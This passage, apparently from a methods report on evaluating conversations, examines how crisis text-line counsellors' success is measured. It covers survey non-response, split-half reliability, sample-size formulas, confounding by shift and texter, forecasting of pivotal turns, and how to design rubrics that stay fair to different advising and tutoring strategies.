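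In *Crisis text-line interventions*, Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for non-response. Of 380,850 people who texted the service over a year, 22.5% answered. They gave extra weight to respondents who resembled the people who hadn't answered, using 237 features such as the time of day, the length of the conversation and the words in it. The weighted and unweighted estimates were very close. That is mildly reassuring, but weighting can only correct for differences that appear in the records. It can't correct the estimate if two people with similar transcripts felt differently afterwards and only the happier one replied.

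Non-response distorts comparisons less, as long as it follows the same pattern on both sides. Suppose 70 of one counsellor's 100 texters feel better, against 50 of another's. For both counsellors, 30% of the people who feel better answer the survey, but only 10% of the rest do. The recorded success rates would be 87.5% and 75%. Both are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12.5, but the better counsellor still scores higher.

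If texters answered selectively in this way, the better counsellor would also receive more answers (24 against 20). Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how often a counsellor's texters answered and how positive their answers were. Noise in both quantities could have hidden a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

### What counts as feeling better

The success rate also depends on which question is asked. Gould and colleagues had answers from the same 85,877 people to several questions about the same conversations. Nearly a quarter of them skipped the questions about feelings, so the last column leaves out anyone who didn't answer the item.

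| What texters reported | Share of all respondents | Share of those who answered the item |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation was helpful | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Less overwhelmed | 39.5% | 51.7% |
| More hopeful | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Less depressed | 27.6% | 36.1% |

A service could therefore report a success rate of 87% or 36% for the same work, depending on which question it used. Both answers can be true, because a person can find a conversation helpful and still be depressed at the end of it. "Was this helpful?" is a participant's rating of the conversation, while "Are you less depressed?" comes closer to measuring an outcome. The rating also depends heavily on what people thought of the counsellor. Among texters who strongly agreed that their counsellor was genuinely concerned for them, 98.1% called the conversation helpful, but only 62.0% felt more hopeful.

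Reducing several possible answers to success or failure adds another arbitrary choice. *Towards Understanding Counseling Conversations* (Lee, Goldwasser and Schwab Reese, 2024) uses data from a US child abuse hotline that asks people whether they feel more positive after the conversation. In the larger of its two datasets, 604 people answered "a lot", 627 "a little" and 238 "not at all". The hotline's success rate is 84% if "a little" counts as success and 41% if it doesn't.

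Althoff and colleagues' label has a similar weakness at the other end of the scale. It counts "same" as a failure, but someone who was feeling steadily worse that evening may have needed a good counsellor just to stay the same.

The outcome can also depend on who reports it. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, counsellors thought the user felt better after 56% of 4,573 conversations. Of 259 suicidal users who filled in a survey, 83% said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. Most of the gap arises because counsellors chose "not sure" for 34% of the conversations. When they did give a judgement, it was "better" 85% of the time.

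### From conversations to counsellors

Althoff and colleagues compared counsellors instead of trying to explain why individual conversations succeeded. They did this partly to study general strategies rather than the features of particular problems, and partly because they considered the outcome of one conversation too noisy. Even a very good counsellor will sometimes do everything right and fail to make the person feel better. The researchers reasoned that such bad luck should even out over many conversations.

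The researchers found 113 counsellors who had more than 15 labelled conversations of at least 30 messages each. They labelled the 40 with the highest success rates (66.3% to 85.5%) "more successful" and the 40 with the lowest (42.1% to 58.6%) "less successful". They then compared how the two groups wrote, including their responses to vague opening messages.

Sixteen conversations give only a rough estimate of a counsellor's success rate. If the true rate is 62%, the observed rate will typically miss it by about 12 percentage points. If 113 equally skilled counsellors each had 16 labelled conversations, ranking them by results would still produce a top 40 that starts at about 67% and a bottom 40 that ends at about 57%, much like the real groups. A ranking alone therefore can't establish differences in skill. The real differences weren't necessarily luck, though, because counsellors with more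 conversations would vary less by chance.

Althoff and colleagues also found that more and less successful counsellors dealt with similar mixes of problems, and that the more successful ones did better across all kinds of issue. But the most direct check is whether counsellors who do well in one set of conversations also do well in another.

### How repeatable is a counsellor's record?

Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, ran this check on Crisis Text Line counsellors. They split each counsellor's first 50 conversations into even-numbered and odd-numbered sets of 25 and averaged the outcome scores in each set. Across counsellors, the correlation between the two averages was 0.45. It dropped to 0.009 when they paired one counsellor's average with a different counsellor's.

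So counsellors do differ in a lasting way, but 25 conversations measure the difference poorly. The Spearman–Brown formula, which earlier gave the reliability of an average of several raters, also works for an average of several conversations. Run backwards, it gives the reliability of one conversation, *r*, from the reliability *R* of an average of *k*:

*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*) = 0.45 / (25 − 24 × 0.45) ≈ 0.03

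Run forwards again, it shows how reliability grows with the number of conversations.

| Conversations per counsellor | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.62 |
| 122 | 0.80 |
| 275 | 0.90 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for comparing people, takes about 120 conversations per counsellor. Only 23% of Crisis Text Line's volunteer counsellors ever hold more than 125, and those who do take six months on average to get there.

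The figure of 0.03 means that lasting differences between counsellors account for about 3% of the variation in scores between conversations. The other 97% includes the texter's situation, the counsellor's good and bad days, and errors in the score. Counsellors could still matter a lot, because the figure would be zero if they were all equally skilled, however much good they did. But the score from one conversation is almost useless as evidence about the counsellor, even though it may still accurately describe how that conversation ended. People who use these services repeatedly have noticed the variation, and several of the young adults interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* called them "hit or miss".

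The calculation treats a counsellor's conversations as interchangeable samples of a fixed level of skill, with independent errors, which is only roughly true. Counsellors improve on average, although 36% of those with at least 125 conversations did not. Alternating even and odd conversations spreads gradual improvement equally over both sets, but an average over 122 conversations still combines a counsellor's first conversations with those held after six months' experience. Nguyen and colleagues also used a rank correlation, whereas the formula assumes an ordinary correlation, so the estimate of 120 is best read as "somewhere above 100".

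Part of the 0.45 may not reflect skill. Someone who always works the same night shift meets similar texters in both sets, and this alone would make the two averages more alike. Measuring skill would then take even more conversations.

This test, too, measured the outcome without a survey. Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, read the last six turns of each conversation and rated how well it had ended from 1 to 5. This gives every conversation a score, which avoids the problem of non-response, but the score measures how the ending looks rather than how the texter feels. Lee and colleagues warn that people often thank the counsellor out of courtesy and then report in the survey that they don't feel more positive. Althoff and colleagues noticed this too. A counsellor who says goodbye warmly could get high scores in both sets of conversations, and that consistency would show up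 as reliability in the split-half test.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the model's scores. One of them read 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least two points, picked the conversation in each pair that had ended better, and agreed with the model on 47 pairs. This is a good result, but pairs with a larger gap in scores are easier to judge. Going by the published distribution of scores, about 58% of randomly chosen pairs would differ by one point or not at all, and the check did not include those. The researchers also used a simple rule to find conversations in which the texter had stopped replying, and the model gave 94% of these a score of 3 or less.

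Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with survey answers. They tried to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would get better ratings, based on the ratings each received in their first 40 conversations. They were right 53.1% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With 29% of texters responding, 40 conversations yield only about 12 ratings, so the poor prediction doesn't show that the counsellors were equally good.

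### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose one counselling service, or one chatbot, has a true success rate of 60% and another has 70%. The usual sample-size formula gives the number of labelled conversations needed on each side:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For success rates of 0.60 and 0.70, the formula gives 356 labels per side. If 19.2% of people answer the survey, each side needs about 1,850 conversations to collect that many labels.

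| True success rates | Labelled conversations per side | Conversations per side at a 19.2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 82 | about 430 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | about 1,850 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 | about 7,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. A gap of 10 points is not small for this field. If a yes-or-no label were as reliable as the model's scores, individual counsellors' true success rates would typically lie within about 9 points of the average.

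The formula assumes that conversations are independent. Conversations with the same counsellor aren't quite independent, because a good counsellor raises the result of all of them. Even with a reliability of only 0.03, each side would need about 76% more conversations, or roughly 630, if its counsellors had 25 labelled conversations apiece.

A popular chatbot can reach these numbers quickly, so collecting enough outcome labels is easier for its developers than for a volunteer service. But, as with ratings, a larger sample doesn't remove bias. If dissatisfied users of one chatbot tend to close the window without answering, while those of the other stay to complain, a survey of a million conversations will give a precise but wrong estimate of the difference in satisfaction between the two groups.

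### Separating the counsellor from the circumstances

Even a reliable difference in outcomes may have nothing to do with what the counsellor does. Zhang and colleagues consider a service that wants to give more conversations to its better counsellors. The service knows how each counsellor tends to behave, such as whether they write long messages or use cheerful language, and wants to know whether a given tendency leads to better results. The researchers give two reasons why a simple comparison can mislead.

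One is assignment, meaning who gets which texter. The observed difference between counsellors J and K has two parts:

observed difference = (J's results with J's texters − K's results with J's texters) + (K's results with J's texters − K's results with K's texters)

The first bracket is the effect the service wants to know. The second is bias, because it compares one counsellor's results across two groups of texters. Nobody can observe K's results with J's texters, so the service can't simply measure the two parts separately.

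Outcomes can vary with the time of day. In Zhang and colleagues' data, texters stayed to a proper close in 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 am, but in only 68% of those between noon and 6 pm. Two equally good counsellors could therefore differ by seven points because one works nights and the other works afternoons. The share of conversations about suicidal thoughts also varied, from 28% in the morning to 22% in the afternoon.

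A common remedy is to compare conversations that match on recorded features, such as the main issue. That leaves out everything the records don't contain, most importantly the texter's state of mind. Zhang and colleagues used a better method. Counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns texters to them more or less at random, so the researchers compared counsellors only within the same shift, which they defined as the same six-hour block on the same day of the week within a three-month period.

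Althoff and colleagues' earlier data are less conclusive on this point. Counsellors then picked their own texters from a queue, and took the one at the top only about 60% of the time. The more and less successful counsellors did so equally often, but may have skipped people for different reasons. The more successful counsellors' texters also opened with slightly longer descriptions of their problem (12.1 words against 10.7), and conversations that began with longer descriptions were more likely to succeed. So the more successful counsellors may have had a slightly easier job.

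The other source of bias is that counsellors react to the person they are talking to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "you're welcome", which counsellors write after a texter thanks them. Texters who say thank you are more likely to be satisfied, so the phrase will correlate with good outcomes, but telling counsellors to write it more often would not improve those outcomes. Similarly, a counsellor may sound cheerful because the texter is already feeling better.

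To break this link, the researchers took each counsellor's first 80 conversations, measured the counsellor's behaviour in the even-numbered ones, and counted successes in the odd-numbered ones. A grateful texter in conversation 12 can affect how the counsellor writes in that conversation, but not how conversation 13 turns out. Any remaining connection between behaviour and success has to come from something the counsellor brings to both sets of conversations, or from similar texters in both. The comparison within shifts is meant to remove the second source.

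Zhang and colleagues applied these corrections one after the other to the records of 4,861 counsellors, using two outcomes. The first was whether the texter said the conversation was helpful, and 87% of those who answered said it was. The second was whether the conversation came to a proper close or ended because the texter stopped replying, and 72% of conversations closed properly.

- *Conversation length and closure.* Counsellors with longer conversations seemed to be much better at bringing them to a close. The link shrank drastically when the researchers measured length and closure in different conversations, and was no longer significant within shifts. It was close to a tautology, because a conversation that the texter abandons is short by definition.
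- *Positive language.* Conversations with more cheerful counsellors had better outcomes, but this came largely from circumstances. Some texters were probably easier to help from the start.
- *Longer messages.* Counsellors who tended to write more per message got better ratings, and this link survived both corrections.
- *Echoing the texter's words.* So did the link between better ratings and replies that resembled the texter's previous message.

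The last result seems to conflict with Althoff and colleagues' finding that more successful counsellors echoed the texter's opening description less. Both could be right, because the two studies used different outcomes and measured similarity at different points in the conversation. But the apparent conflict is a reason not to turn either finding into advice.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated giving all the conversations in a shift to the quarter of the service's counsellors whose habits predicted the best ratings. Ratings improved in 74% of the 55 shifts they could study. The same exercise brought no significant improvement in closure, as one would expect if most of the apparent effects on closure were spurious. The simulation did not account for the possibility that the extra work might wear out the chosen volunteers.

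The corrections depend on assumptions about the service that are only approximately true. Crisis Text Line moves people with clear suicidal intentions up the queue, so assignment within a shift isn't entirely random. Experienced counsellors sometimes handle several texters at once, so one conversation can affect another.

A more basic limit is that the method can help select counsellors but doesn't show what to teach them. Long messages may only be a sign that a counsellor is articulate, in which case choosing counsellors who write a lot would help, but telling the others to write more would not. Zhang and colleagues say the effect of changing a counsellor's behaviour is harder to estimate, because they can no longer average over many conversations to cancel out the circumstances of each.

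Chatbot developers can avoid part of this difficulty by randomly assigning users to two versions, which crisis services are reluctant to do. Random assignment removes the first bias from a comparison of whole systems. The second bias remains if they then search the transcripts for the phrases that made the winning version better, because what a chatbot says also depends on what its users say.

### Which turn made the difference?

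A conversation's outcome comes once, at the end, but people who train counsellors or language models want to know which replies led to it. The obvious approach is to measure the texter's distress before and after each reply. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, all with texters who identified as Black. A language model labelled the emotion in each message, and the researchers converted the labels into distress scores between 0 and 1. They calculated the change after a reply by subtracting the score of the texter's previous message from the score of the next one.

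Such changes are a poor way to judge single replies. After a message with a negative emotion, the texter's next message was also negative 84.1% of the time, so a reply can be good without any visible effect on the next turn. A good question may even lead the person to share something worse than what they had said so far. The labels can also be wrong. The model labeled one message "hopeful" because the writer mentioned a son who understood, when the message was mainly about how alone the writer felt. Gong and colleagues argue that the course of a conversation provides information that single labels and the ending can't. They sort conversations by their whole path, for instance separating those in which distress eases early from those in which it eases only near the end.

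Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, connect individual turns to the final outcome by forecasting. They call a moment pivotal if the expected outcome depends heavily on what the counsellor says next. Their method has three steps:

1. After each message from the texter, a language model trained on 10,000 of the service's conversations writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send.
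2. A second model, the forecaster, reads the conversation so far with each of these replies added, and estimates the probability that the texter will eventually abandon it.
3. The researchers calculate how much the ten estimates vary.

In symbols, where *u*₁ … *u*ₖ are the messages so far and *u*′ is a possible next reply:

PIVₖ = Var over *u*′ of P(outcome | *u*₁ … *u*ₖ, *u*′)

Suppose there are only four possible replies. If the forecasts after them are 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, the variance is about 0.04, and the choice of reply seems to matter a great deal. If they are 43%, 44%, 46% and 47%, the variance is about 0.0003. The average forecast is 45% in both cases, so the variance doesn't measure danger. A texter who writes "What should I do now?" tends to create a pivotal moment, but one who says late in the conversation that they hate everything may not, because by then no reply is likely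 to change the forecast.

Measuring how much the replies themselves vary would be simpler, but it would pick out the wrong moments. "What is your name?" has thousands of possible answers, and hardly any of them affects how the conversation ends.

Nobody has a list of truly pivotal moments to compare with, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for indirect signs. Counsellors took an average of 102 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal tenth, even though they didn't write longer replies. This suggests they noticed something, but the 7.5-second difference is modest. In another test, one of the researchers saw the moments the method rated most and least pivotal in each of 20 conversations, and agreed with the method about which was more pivotal in 16. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Comparing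 the two extremes of a conversation is also the easiest version of the task.

The researchers also measured how the forecast changed once the counsellor had replied and the texter had responded:

RIₖ = P(abandons | *u*₁ … *u*ₖ) − P(abandons | *u*₁ … *u*ₖ₊₂)

A positive value means the outlook improved. The changes were much larger after pivotal moments and were positive about as often as negative. In conversations that ended well, the counsellor's replies at these moments improved the outlook more often than in conversations that ended badly.

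This support is weaker than it first appears. The same forecaster supplies both measures, so if it overreacts to certain phrases, its forecasts will show large variance before the reply and large changes after it, whether or not those phrases affect real texters. The link to the actual ending avoids this circularity, because the forecaster isn't given the endings of these conversations. But if a forecaster is better than chance, its forecasts will tend to move towards the true ending as it reads more, and will move most where they are most sensitive.

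*Adapting from Downturns* uses the idea in reverse, to find where a bad conversation went wrong. In each conversation with a score of 1 or 2, the researchers measure how much the forecast probability of abandonment changes between the point before each counsellor message and the point after the texter's next message. The largest increase marks the "downturn".

The interval contains the texter's response as well as the counsellor's reply. If the counsellor asks a sensible question and the texter then reveals a plan for suicide, the forecast may worsen sharply, and the method will mark the question as the point where the conversation went wrong, even though asking it may have been exactly the right thing to do.

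Nguyen, Olson and colleagues tested whether downturns are informative by using them to distinguish counsellors who had improved over their careers from those who hadn't. A model given summaries of how counsellors had changed their responses to downturns was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% when the summaries covered randomly chosen moments and 54.6% when they covered the moments when the texter's mood fell most. Guessing would give 50%. Downturns did best, as one would hope, but the test set contained only about 300 counsellors, so their 3.5-point lead over random moments could be partly luck.

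Every step depends on the forecaster, which was right about 73% of the time on a set of conversations where guessing would score 50%. Althoff and colleagues had similar success predicting the survey answer. Given the first 80% of one successful and one unsuccessful conversation, their model would rank the two correctly about 71% of the time. Privacy rules restricted the later researchers to small models that could run on their own servers, so current models might forecast better. Some outcomes will still be impossible to predict from the text, such as a conversation ending because the texter's phone battery dies.

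The simulated replies also limit the method. Ten typical replies won't include the unusual one that an exceptional counsellor would have thought of, so the method may classify a moment as hopeless when it is only too hard for most counsellors. Abandonment is also a narrow outcome. The 2025 study compared conversations that texters abandoned with conversations they rated as helpful, leaving out those in which someone stayed politely to the end and gained nothing.

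A better forecaster wouldn't solve the causal problem, because it would still learn only which replies usually precede which endings. It would therefore inherit both of the biases that Zhang and colleagues describe. For example, counsellors may write short, cautious messages to people who are already drifting away. The forecaster would then learn that short messages predict abandonment, and would give a low score to a short reply even when the texter needed one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between replies at pivotal moments and outcomes. Establishing one would take an experiment, such as alerting a randomly chosen half of counsellors when a pivotal moment arrives and comparing how many texters stay in each group's conversations.

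## How can a score be fair to different strategies that work?

A rubric built around open questions would fail a good adviser who works differently, as the job conversation showed. Rubric writers can avoid this, but the fairest rubrics take the most work because they have to fit each situation.

### How successful counsellors write

Althoff and colleagues, who sorted crisis counsellors into a more and a less successful group by texters' survey answers, also compared how much the two groups changed their language when a conversation went badly. They cut every conversation into fifths and, for each fifth, counted the words each group used in conversations that ended well and in those that ended badly. They gave less weight to words that appear in most conversations, a standard method called TF-IDF. They then calculated the cosine distance between each group's two sets of counts, which is 0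 when the proportions are identical and grows as the wording diverges.

In the first fifth of the conversation, the two groups of counsellors didn't differ significantly. After that, the distance between their language in successful and failed conversations grew, and it grew much more for the more successful group. Althoff and colleagues infer that these counsellors notice when a conversation is going badly and adapt. Another possible explanation is that good counsellors fail mostly with unusual cases, where any counsellor would need unusual words.

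The groups also handled ambiguity differently. The researchers treated shorter first descriptions of a texter's problem as more ambiguous. Both groups answered short descriptions by writing more than the texter had, especially the more successful group. The researchers then grouped nearly identical descriptions and compared the replies.

| Counsellor's reply to similar descriptions | More successful | Less successful |
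|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.8 words | 11.8 words |
| Contains a check question ("that sounds like ...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Checks for suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Contains a hedge such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |

A check question reflects back what the counsellor has understood, without adding an opinion or advice. The more successful counsellors used one three times as often, but a rubric that required one in this reply would still fail 87% of their replies. The true share may be somewhat lower, since the researchers searched for set phrases and would have missed unusual wordings.

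Althoff and colleagues also counted how many near-copies of each reply were in the data. The more successful counsellors' replies had fewer, so although these counsellors shared some habits, they seem to have adapted their wording to each person. This held equally whether conversations ended well or badly, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because easy texters gave counsellors more room to be original.

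All of these findings are correlations. Effort alone could explain many of them, because a counsellor who tries harder will write longer and less repetitive replies, and may help people more for other reasons.

### Do skilled counsellors differ from one another?

The best evidence that counsellors' language diverges with experience comes from *Finding Your Voice* (Zhang, Filbin and colleagues, 2019), which followed 3,475 Crisis Text Line counsellors through their first 120 conversations. The study measured how well word frequencies from some of a counsellor's messages, or from a randomly chosen peer's, predicted the words in that counsellor's other conversations. Poorer prediction means more varied language. Between the first 20 and last 20 of these conversations, 73% of counsellors became more different from their peers, and 58% became more varied across their own conversations.

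Counsellors who used more varied language got slightly better ratings. Among experienced counsellors, texters found 89% of the conversations they rated helpful when the counsellor was in the most varied third, and 86% when the counsellor was in the least varied third. An easy run of texters could both make a counsellor's language more varied and improve their ratings, so Zhang and colleagues also compared each counsellor's variety in conversations 40 to 80 with their ratings in conversations 80 to 120. They still found a difference.

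Different words don't always mean different strategies. As counsellors gained experience, they dropped formal words from the training material and picked up "hey" and "gotcha", but they may still have been using the same techniques. Variety in counsellors' early language was also barely better than guessing for predicting who would improve. Nguyen and colleagues' predictions based on it were right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

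Two of the researchers' examples show how a count of behaviours could mislead. Both counsellors began asking suicidal texters more direct questions over the years. Results improved for the counsellor who also expressed more care, but not for the one who became more distant. A rubric that counted questions would have recorded the same progress in both. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

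### When encouragement is the wrong reply

A tutoring strategy that works for most students can fail with a particular one. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws on 300 published case studies of students with learning or behavioural difficulties, which record what teachers tried and whether it worked. A language model turned these into 923 short dialogues, each ending with the student refusing, withdrawing or otherwise making the lesson hard to continue. The model under test then writes the tutor's next message or a plan for the coming weeks.

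In one case, a student won't present her work because she believes it is wrong, and calls herself stupid. The strategy in the case study was to check the work with her and confirm that it was accurate. The tested models told her that mistakes are fine, which didn't address her belief. In another case, a normally quiet student gets nervous while helping to teach a science lesson. The strategy there was for the teacher to sit back like a pupil and step in only if the science went wrong, but the models kept coaching him to breathe and speak up. These replies would probably have scored highly on a general rubric for tutors that gives marks for warmth and support.

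The rubrics in *TutorCaseBench* list an average of two or three strategies that worked for that kind of student, and a reply succeeds if it clearly carries out any one of them. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 55.8% of cases. As with the counsellors, the more successful models gave less templated replies. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest, wrote "take a deep breath" in half of its next messages, while the three strongest models each used their most common four-word phrase in 6% to 9%. Across the models, variety and success had a rank correlation of 0.80. However, stronger models probably do many other things better too, and the link disappeared for long-term plans.

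The success rates are also less certain than they look. A case study shows only that a strategy seemed to work for one student. Other strategies might also have worked, but a good reply that no teacher in the source had tried would count as a failure.

### One reference answer or several

Before judge models became common, researchers often scored a chatbot's reply by its similarity to a single reference answer, usually what a person had said at that point in a real or scripted conversation. This works poorly when many different replies would be good. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller reporting a break-in to an emergency operator. If the reference is "When was this break-in?", then "Is anyone hurt or injured?" scores close to zero on a measure that counts shared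 words, although it may well be the better question.

To see how far extra references would help, the researchers had online workers write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in 1,000 everyday conversations. They scored each chatbot reply against whichever reference it matched best:

score(*y*) = max over *r* in *R* of *d*(*y*, *r*)

Here *y* is the reply, *R* is the set of references and *d* is any measure of similarity. For example, when a restaurant customer asked for the check, one chatbot said it would grab it and be right back. People gave this reply 5 out of 5. The original reference asked how everything was. On BLEU-2, a measure based on shared words and word pairs, the chatbot's reply scored 0.03 against that reference and 0.33 with the extra references.

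Using several references also corrected the ranking of replies written by people. With one reference, these replies scored below the best chatbot's on all six similarity measures that Gupta and colleagues reported for the full test set. With several, they scored highest on four of the six. Agreement with human ratings of individual replies also improved but remained weak. The correlation for BLEU-2 rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and no other measure did noticeably better. The gains mostly came from the first three to five references and levelled off at around eight.

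Writing more references, however many, solves only part of the problem. Extra references raise the scores of dull replies as well as good ones, and some questions are more open than others. "Would you like to dance?" has few natural answers, while "What did you do yesterday?" has countless ones. Whole conversations are even harder to score. With just four good replies at each of six turns, there would be 4,096 sequences of good replies, even if the other person always answered the same way.

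A reference answer can still be useful for checking a rubric. Rein and colleagues have one for each conversation in their crisis benchmark, and they use it to show that a single reply can meet the criteria. The reference answers earned 98.7% of the available score. They don't compare the models' replies with these answers.

### Two advisers with the same success rate

Suppose half of an adviser's clients have thought about a decision for months and want an opinion, while the other half have hardly begun to think. Giving advice helps 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, while asking questions helps 50% of the first group and 90% of the second. An adviser who always gives advice and one who always asks questions will therefore each help 70% of their clients.

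Suppose a group of advice-givers writes a rubric with weights of 0.5 for a clear recommendation, 0.3 for the reasons behind it and 0.2 for open questions. An adviser who always gives advice would score 0.8 in every conversation, and one who always asks questions would score 0.2. A group that believed in questions might write the career-advice rubric described earlier, which would reverse the scores. Even if every rater applied either rubric perfectly, the ranking would not show which adviser helps more people.

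A third adviser works out which kind of client they have and chooses accordingly, which helps 90%. The advice-givers' rubric gives this adviser 0.8 in half of the conversations and 0.2 in the other half, an average of 0.5. So the adviser who helps the most people ranks below one who helps 70%. An adviser who often misjudges clients can still help more people by choosing. If they identify the right kind with probability *p*, they help a share of 0.5 + 0.4*p*. That is 80% when *p* is 0.75, and more than either fixed strategy whenever *p* is above one half.

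Overall success rates would show that the third adviser does better but not why, because the two fixed strategies both succeed 70% of the time overall. To find out why, someone would have to record the kind of client before each conversation and assign the strategies at random. If the strategies' success rates differed as much as 90% and 50% do, the formula from the previous section would require only about 20 labelled conversations per strategy for each kind of client. Real differences are probably much smaller and would require far more conversations.

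The example also depends on an even mix of clients. If 80% of them wanted an opinion, always giving advice would help 82% of clients and always asking questions would help 58%. The advice-givers' rubric would then rank those two strategies correctly, but still not the third.

### Finding a one-sided rubric

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, call a rubric rigid if it demands one method when several would do. They class this as a failure of validity, separate from the vague wording that makes raters disagree. To detect it, they borrow a measure from educational testing, the content validity ratio:

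CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *N* is the number of experts on a panel and *n* is the number who call a criterion essential. If one of five experts thinks a career adviser must ask at least five open questions, that criterion's ratio is −0.6. When the researchers made half of a rubric's criteria rigid, the rubric's average ratio fell by roughly 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

They also checked the weights of 48 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. In 10 of them, the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. But one language model played all five roles on the panel, and those roles may share the same idea of good practice, so a rubric for advisers would need real people from both schools.

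Another way to test a rubric is to score different attempts with it. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. Two attempts earn the same score, although only one produces totals that update when the figures change, which the user would surely want, so the rubric is too loose. Someone writing a rubric for advice could score transcripts from advisers who get similar results with different styles. A large gap between their scores, such as 0.8 against 0.2, would be a good reason to rewrite the rubric.

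### Rubrics that allow several routes

The next table applies three possible repairs to the three advisers.

| Measure | Always gives advice | Always asks questions | Chooses by client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients helped | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Advice-givers' rubric | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two schools' rubrics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full marks for either approach | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full marks for the approach that suits the client | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

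*Authors from different schools.* One school isn't enough, because experts' criteria depend partly on their background. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write checklists for practical exams often disagree about what to include and how much it should count, partly because of their specialty and where they trained. Averaging two schools' rubrics removes the bias, but then all three advisers get the same score. It is better to ask members of the second school which criteria a good adviser could do without. The rubric's authors can then keep what both schools consider essential and offer the rest as alternatives.

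A criterion can accept any of several acts, such as "gives a reasoned recommendation, or asks questions that move the person towards their own decision". This is fair to both schools and easy to write, but in the example everyone earns full marks. Like giving credit at any turn, it also gives a scorer more chances to award credit by mistake. An effective act that nobody thought to list will earn nothing.

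Criteria can also describe the result a reply must achieve and leave the method open. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) does this for web applications, where a criterion might require that a panel opens after a click, however the programmer brings that about. *RefGrader* (2025) awards points in mathematical proofs for milestones that several methods can reach. A scorer can check both kinds of criteria from the finished work. The equivalent for advice might be "the person can say what they would gain and lose by leaving". Meeting this criterion depends on the client as well as the adviser, so its scores have some of the same noise as an outcome metric.

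Only criteria for the situation (the last row of the table) rank the third adviser first and the other two equal. The person writing the criteria doesn't have to judge every client correctly. If they misjudged one in four, the third adviser would still average 0.75, against 0.5 for each of the others.

The drawback is how much work this takes: Rein and colleagues needed 6,901 criteria for their 718 conversations. The clinicians' weights are also comparable only within a conversation, since the totals range from 25 to 291. And the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the authors knew what the final reply had to deal with. In a live conversation, the client may not reveal what they need until the fourth turn, so someone would have to write or adjust the rubric afterwards.

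Even rubrics written for one situation can follow a template. The drafting model had instructions to write one criterion for each of the seven dimensions, so every draft included a criterion requiring a disclaimer. After the clinicians' edits, 669 of the 718 rubrics still had one. The median model met only 8.3% of these criteria. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the disclaimer criteria result from their design and are not a clinical finding.

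*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, argues that mistakes are often easier to list than virtues when good answers vary widely, so some rubric authors may prefer to list errors. Both schools of advisers could agree that a reply shouldn't ignore what the person said about their savings. But a reply can avoid mistakes without being good. In the crisis benchmark, the median model met 98.2% of the criteria about not moralising and 94.5% of those about harmless replies, but only 46.0% of those about calming the person down. The survey also cites expert legal work, where choosing between two answers worked much better than scoring each with a rubric. With that method, authors don't have to list every good strategy, although the person choosing may still favour their own school.

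### The cost in agreement

Looser criteria can lower agreement between raters. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, raters scored doctors performing ultrasound scans of the heart. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for the total on a detailed checklist and 0.61 for an overall rating. Checklist totals also rose with experience, with medians of 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. But agreement was 0.66 for the mean checklist score, so much of the checklist's advantage may have come from totalling the marks rather than averaging them.

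An interview often lacks the fairly standard procedure of a scan. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) draws the conclusion in its title from a study of practical exams in psychiatry and family medicine. One possible reason is that experienced doctors lose marks for skipping questions they no longer need. Later research has mostly been more favorable to checklists, so this is a risk to test for, not a reason to abandon them.

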